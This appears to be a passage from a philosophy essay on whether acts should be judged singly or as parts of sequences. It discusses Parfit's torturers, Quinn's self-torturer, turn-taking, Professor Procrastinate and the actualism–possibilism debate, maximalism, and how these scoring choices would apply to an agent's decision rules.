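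Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends judging acts singly by appealing to each act's chance of causing harm. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post about his argument, begins with threshold cases. If a shop orders another N chickens whenever it has sold N, one purchase has a 1 in N chance of causing N deaths, so it causes one death on average. Kagan argues that the torturers' case is similar, because somewhere in the series two neighbouring states must feel different. Suppose each victim's pain rises through ten levels over the thousand presses. A torturer who doesn't know which presses raise the level has a 1% chance of raising any given victim's pain by one level. Over a thousand victims, he should expect to add ten levels in total, which is equivalent to one victim's full torture.

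This reply also depends on denying the first premise. Kagan's argument implies a change in how the pain feels, but the victim may be unable to detect that change by comparing the two states. Someone who thinks only detectable changes matter will not be persuaded.

Parfit prefers to judge each torturer's act by what the torturers do together rather than by what each press adds. Suppose only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims are already, from natural causes, in as much pain as 500 presses would produce. The torturer presses his button once. This has the same effect as the 501st press on an ordinary day, so if the suffering it adds makes that press wrong, his press is wrong too. Parfit is inclined to accept this, but he knows many people who don't. He therefore relies on the principle that, roughly, an act is wrong if the agent knows that he belongs to a group whose acts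 together cause great suffering.

Torturers are an extreme example of a common problem. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) says it arises whenever people could prevent serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, yet no one person's choice seems to make a difference. Consumer choices and climate change are standard examples.

Judging acts by the group they belong to needs a limit. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people fill a cart with water for wounded men by each pouring in a pint. If you then arrive with one more pint, pouring it in would make you part of a group that helps the men, but your pint would only make the cart overflow. Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already large enough. This exception depends on what one more act would add, so anyone judging acts by their group must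 still consider single acts.

Scoring each agent's own sequence of acts would condemn the torturers who each turned a switch a thousand times, but not those who use the new method, because each of their sequences is a single press. Someone who accepts the first premise has to score everybody's acts together.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a case where one person takes all the steps and suffers all the harm. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down.

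1. He cannot feel any difference in comfort between neighbouring settings.
2. If two settings feel the same, the one with an extra $10,000 is better for him.
3. So at every setting, he should turn the dial up.
4. If he always does so, he ends up in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) reject the first premise. If he felt no discomfort at 0 and every setting felt the same as the one before, he would feel no discomfort at 1,000. He does feel discomfort there, so at least one pair of adjacent settings must feel different. They compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts, which cannot register every small increase but still changes its reading at some point.

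They suggest that he think of each setting as a set of chances. At setting 10, for example, he might feel no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time. At setting 11, the figures might be 81% and 19%. He should then ask whether the extra discomfort, for the rest of his life, is worth $10,000.

In Erik Carlson's 1996 revision of the puzzle, some steps do hurt slightly more, but never enough to outweigh $10,000. The premise to deny is now that no step's added pain outweighs the money. If pain and money can be measured on one scale, a thousand small losses can outweigh a thousand gains only if at least one loss outweighs its own gain. Voorhoeve and Binmore think the premise is tempting because people often treat small differences as ties, which can make preferences run in a circle, as with the wind farm layouts. The man ignores the added pain at each step, then finds that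 it matters more than the money when he compares the last setting with the first.

If he had a consistent score for each setting that combined pain and money, he could safely judge one step at a time and stop when the next step would lower the score. He would stop at the best setting as long as the score rises up to that setting and falls after it.

Other philosophers accept that the man's preferences are circular. Duncan MacIntosh's *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) denies that it is irrational to act on such preferences. He concludes that the man should go all the way to 1,000, since at each setting he would be worse off staying than moving. Chrisoula Andreou disagrees and thinks an agent should not always follow his preferences among the options in front of him.

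Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, offer a reason to look beyond single steps. Some projects have no definite moment of completion, and avoiding a life of pain may be one of them. A person can ruin such a project through a series of steps, none of which ruins it alone. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument fails if such projects are just examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. He also thinks the argument doesn't work for the self-torturer.

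Most people would probably advise the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2017) discusses a solution based on plans and considers it incomplete. When the man reaches his chosen setting, one more step will look as attractive as ever, so he needs a reason to keep to his plan.

### Taking turns

Turn-taking presents the reverse problem, because each step seems unfair and the series is fair. Femke and Jelle's charging point is an example.

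1. When two people have equal claims, an allocation is fair only if it gives them equal shares.
2. Each evening, one of them gets the charger and the other gets nothing.
3. So no evening's allocation is fair.
4. A series of unfair allocations is unfair.

Alternating would then be unfair, which is hard to believe. Mackenzie and Komornik's *Fairly taking turns* (2023) describes taking turns as "one of the simplest methods of achieving fairness" and gives the examples of children sharing a toy and divorced parents sharing custody.

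Someone who evaluates sequences will deny the fourth premise, because equal shares over the whole series are enough. Someone who evaluates single acts can instead deny the first, because what is fair tonight may depend on what happened yesterday. If Femke had the charger last night, giving it to Jelle tonight is fair in itself.

That answer is less convincing for the first evening, when neither of them has waited longer. They could toss a coin. But suppose Femke simply goes first, and the charger breaks the next morning. Whether the first evening was fair now seems to depend on the turn Jelle never got, which supports judging the series. Someone who judges acts singly could reply that Jelle already had a promise of the next turn on the first evening.

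Even when the whole series is judged, strict alternation favours whoever starts if later turns count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per evening, endless alternation is worth 5.26 to Femke, who starts, and 4.74 to Jelle. Mackenzie and Komornik construct schedules that are perfectly equal for people who have the same preferences and are patient enough.

### Professor Procrastinate

The case for judging sequences is weaker when someone would start a good sequence but not finish it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss such a case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), building on work by Holly Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk.

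| What the professor does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Accepts and does not write the review | No job offer |

The professor is able to write the review. But if she accepted, she would freely choose not to write it.

1. She ought to carry out the best sequence she can, which is to accept and write.
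2. If she ought to do two things, she ought to do each of them.
3. So she ought to accept.
4. But if she accepts, the student gets no job offer, which is the worst result.

Actualists reject the third step. They hold that a person ought to do an act if what would actually follow it is better than what would follow any alternative. Declining leads to a second-rate offer and accepting leads to no offer, so the professor should decline. Smith's early version of actualism rejects the first premise. Jackson and Pargetter instead reject the second, holding that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write.

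She can't both decline and write the review, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation of why the two obligations are consistent. She ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, that reason would no longer apply, so she would have neglected no duty.

The most serious objection to actualism is that it excuses people for their own bad character. Suppose a murderer is able to refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists must say that he ought to kill one person today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he also ought to kill nobody on either day, but their theory may then not determine which of these obligations he should act on.

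Possibilists accept the argument's third step. They hold that a person ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The professor should therefore accept, and the murderer should kill nobody. The main objection is that if the professor does what possibilists say she ought to, she brings about the worst result, however terrible. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she won't write the review.

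A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, argues that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. That explains the friend's advice, but the professor has to advise herself, and she knows as well as her friend does what will happen if she accepts.

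Securitists take a middle position, treating a future act as an option only if the person can secure it now, roughly by forming an intention that she would carry out. On this view, the professor should accept if a firm decision today would lead her to write the review, even if she isn't going to make that decision. Otherwise, she should decline.

| View | If a firm decision today would work | If no decision today would work |
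|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Securitism | Accept | Decline |

Securitism excuses fewer failings than actualism, but it faces the same objection when no present decision would prevent the failing. Jacob Ross also describes cases in which what securitism requires changes over time. Suppose Sally is a good person, but kidnappers will corrupt her character. Nothing she decides now would prevent her from killing someone in five years, though she can make sure that she kills one person instead of two. When the time comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitists have to say that she now ought to kill one person in five years, and that in five years she ought to kill nobody. They can reply that people should plan around the parts of their future they can't control, just as they plan around what others will do.

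Cohen and Timmerman defend a fourth view, hybridism, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. As Travis Timmerman explains it, a practical "ought" takes a person's failings into account. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. An act can therefore be sensible without being morally right. This view handles the murderer's case better than plain actualism does, because it allows that today's killing is wrong.

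All of these arguments assume there is a fact about what the person would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think a free person's future is open. If there are only probabilities, an obvious approach is to compare expected results. In Cohen and Timmerman's main example, Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. Accepting and staying sober is worth 20, accepting and getting drunk −20, and declining 15. If the probability that she stays sober is p, accepting has an expected value of 20p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 15 only if p is above 0.875.

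### Judging complete courses of action

Securitists and possibilists disagree about which sequences are options, but they can agree about how a sequence relates to its parts, which is the subject of maximalism. Defenders of maximalism include Douglas Portmore and Campbell Brown, who discusses it in *Maximalism and the structure of acts*. One act implies another if a person can't do the first without doing the second. Visiting Uppsala implies visiting Sweden, and accepting a review and writing it implies accepting it. An act is maximal if no other act implies it, so a maximal act is a course of action with every relevant detail specified.

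Maximalists directly judge only complete courses of action, for example by their consequences. They consider any lesser act permissible if it belongs to a permissible course. Omnists judge every act directly, whether or not it is a complete course.

The case for maximalism comes from three plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. A person ought to do an act if and only if it is her best option.
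2. If she ought to do one act, and it implies another, she ought to do the other.
3. Her best option can imply an act that would not itself turn out best.

The case of Professor Procrastinate illustrates the third claim, provided that accepting and writing the review is really an option for her. That course includes accepting, but if she accepted, she would not write the review. Jackson and Pargetter give up the second claim. Maximalists give up the first for acts that are only part of a course, so the professor may have to accept even though accepting alone would turn out badly.

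The main objection to maximalism is that it seems to approve of accepting on the basis of a review that the professor will never write. Maximalists can reply that approving of one part of a good course of action does not mean approving of every course that includes it. The professor who accepts and then does nothing is still following an impermissible course.

Maximalists can also separate the question of which options a person has from the question of how an option's status depends on the options it is part of, as the review of Portmore's *Opting for the Best* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does. A maximalist who is also a securitist will say that if the professor can't now secure the review, accepting and writing it is not among her options. Declining is then part of the best course she has, and the objection disappears. But such a maximalist inherits the problems of securitism.

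### Can a later good license an earlier wrong?

Maximalism leaves open what makes a complete course permissible. If the answer is its total score, a later good can license an earlier wrong:

1. A course is permissible if no available course has a higher total.
2. A wrong act lowers the total by a limited amount.
3. Sometimes a later good is larger than that amount, and no course without the wrong act does as well.
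4. So a course with the wrong act in it is permissible, and according to maximalism, so is the act.

The third premise excludes many apparent examples. Suppose someone steals 100 euros from a neighbour and later gives 300 euros of her own to a hospital. She could have donated without stealing, so a better course was available and the total does not justify the theft. Requiring only a minimum score, such as a positive total, is more lenient because the donation then offsets the theft, even though the two are unrelated.

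Some early losses are not wrongs. A surgeon's incision injures the patient for a while, but the patient agrees to it and benefits from it. A total handles such cases well, but it is more doubtful when one person suffers and another benefits, or when the act is of a kind that many people would rule out, such as killing. In those cases, people who honour a value instead of promoting it will deny the first premise.

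Denying the second premise is not enough for them. If no other good can outweigh the badness of killing, an agent will never kill for money or comfort. But as with the broken promises, the total is still better if the agent commits one murder today when that is the only way to avoid committing ten next year.

This suggests that constraints must attach to single acts. Suppose they attached to whole courses of action instead, so that a course was permissible only if it contained no killing. This would also forbid the murderer who is able to refrain on both days from killing anyone today. But once he has killed someone, every course counted from the beginning contains a killing, so the constraint gives him no reason to stop, while a constraint on single acts still forbids the next killing. Counting only from the present onwards would solve this, but that is hardly different from constraining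 each act.

However, constraints on single acts can also fail, because harms too small to break them can add up. A rule against causing noticeable pain permits each of the thousand turns of the switch, and a thief who takes one cent from each of a million accounts never takes an amount that anyone would miss. To prevent this, the constraint has to take account of what the agent has already done. It could forbid a turn of the switch that, together with the agent's earlier turns, causes serious pain. This is still a constraint on each act, but whether an act breaks it depends on the agent's earlier acts. If many agents each contribute one turn, the constraint must also take account of what the others do, as Parfit's principle about groups does.

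### What each way of scoring assumes

Someone who scores each step and has the agent always take the best next one assumes that an act's immediate effect settles whether to do it. This is narrower than actualism, since actualists count everything that would follow. Scoring steps can still give the right answer about the torturers and the self-torturer if the scores reflect differences too small to notice. Rounding small harms down to zero would mean accepting the first premise of the argument about the torturers. But scoring steps handles Professor Procrastinate badly, because if accepting pleases the student today, it gets the higher score whatever the professor does afterwards.

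A designer who scores an act by the total value of the sequence it belongs to has to decide which continuation to count. Suppose a household robot can carry a vase safely but usually drops things. Under actualism, its estimate of the total assumes its usual behaviour, so it leaves the vase alone. Under possibilism, the estimate assumes the best behaviour the robot is capable of, so it picks the vase up. Under securitism, it picks the vase up only if deciding now to move slowly would in fact make it do so. Actualism seems the safest of the three for a robot, and the objection that it excuses bad character hardly applies to a machine that is merely clumsy. Whichever continuation the designer counts, scoring by the total alone permits a wrong act when every available sequence without that act scores lower.

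If a designer constrains each step but scores the whole sequence, the agent honours the values behind the constraints and promotes the rest. It refuses to do wrong now even if refusing means it will do ten worse things later. Possibilists can defend this refusal because the agent is able to refrain later too. An actualist estimate of the total would favour the wrong act, so a designer who combines such an estimate with constraints has to accept that the constraints override it. The designer also has to constrain accumulated harm, or the agent may cause, through many small permitted steps, harm that it is forbidden to cause in a single step.
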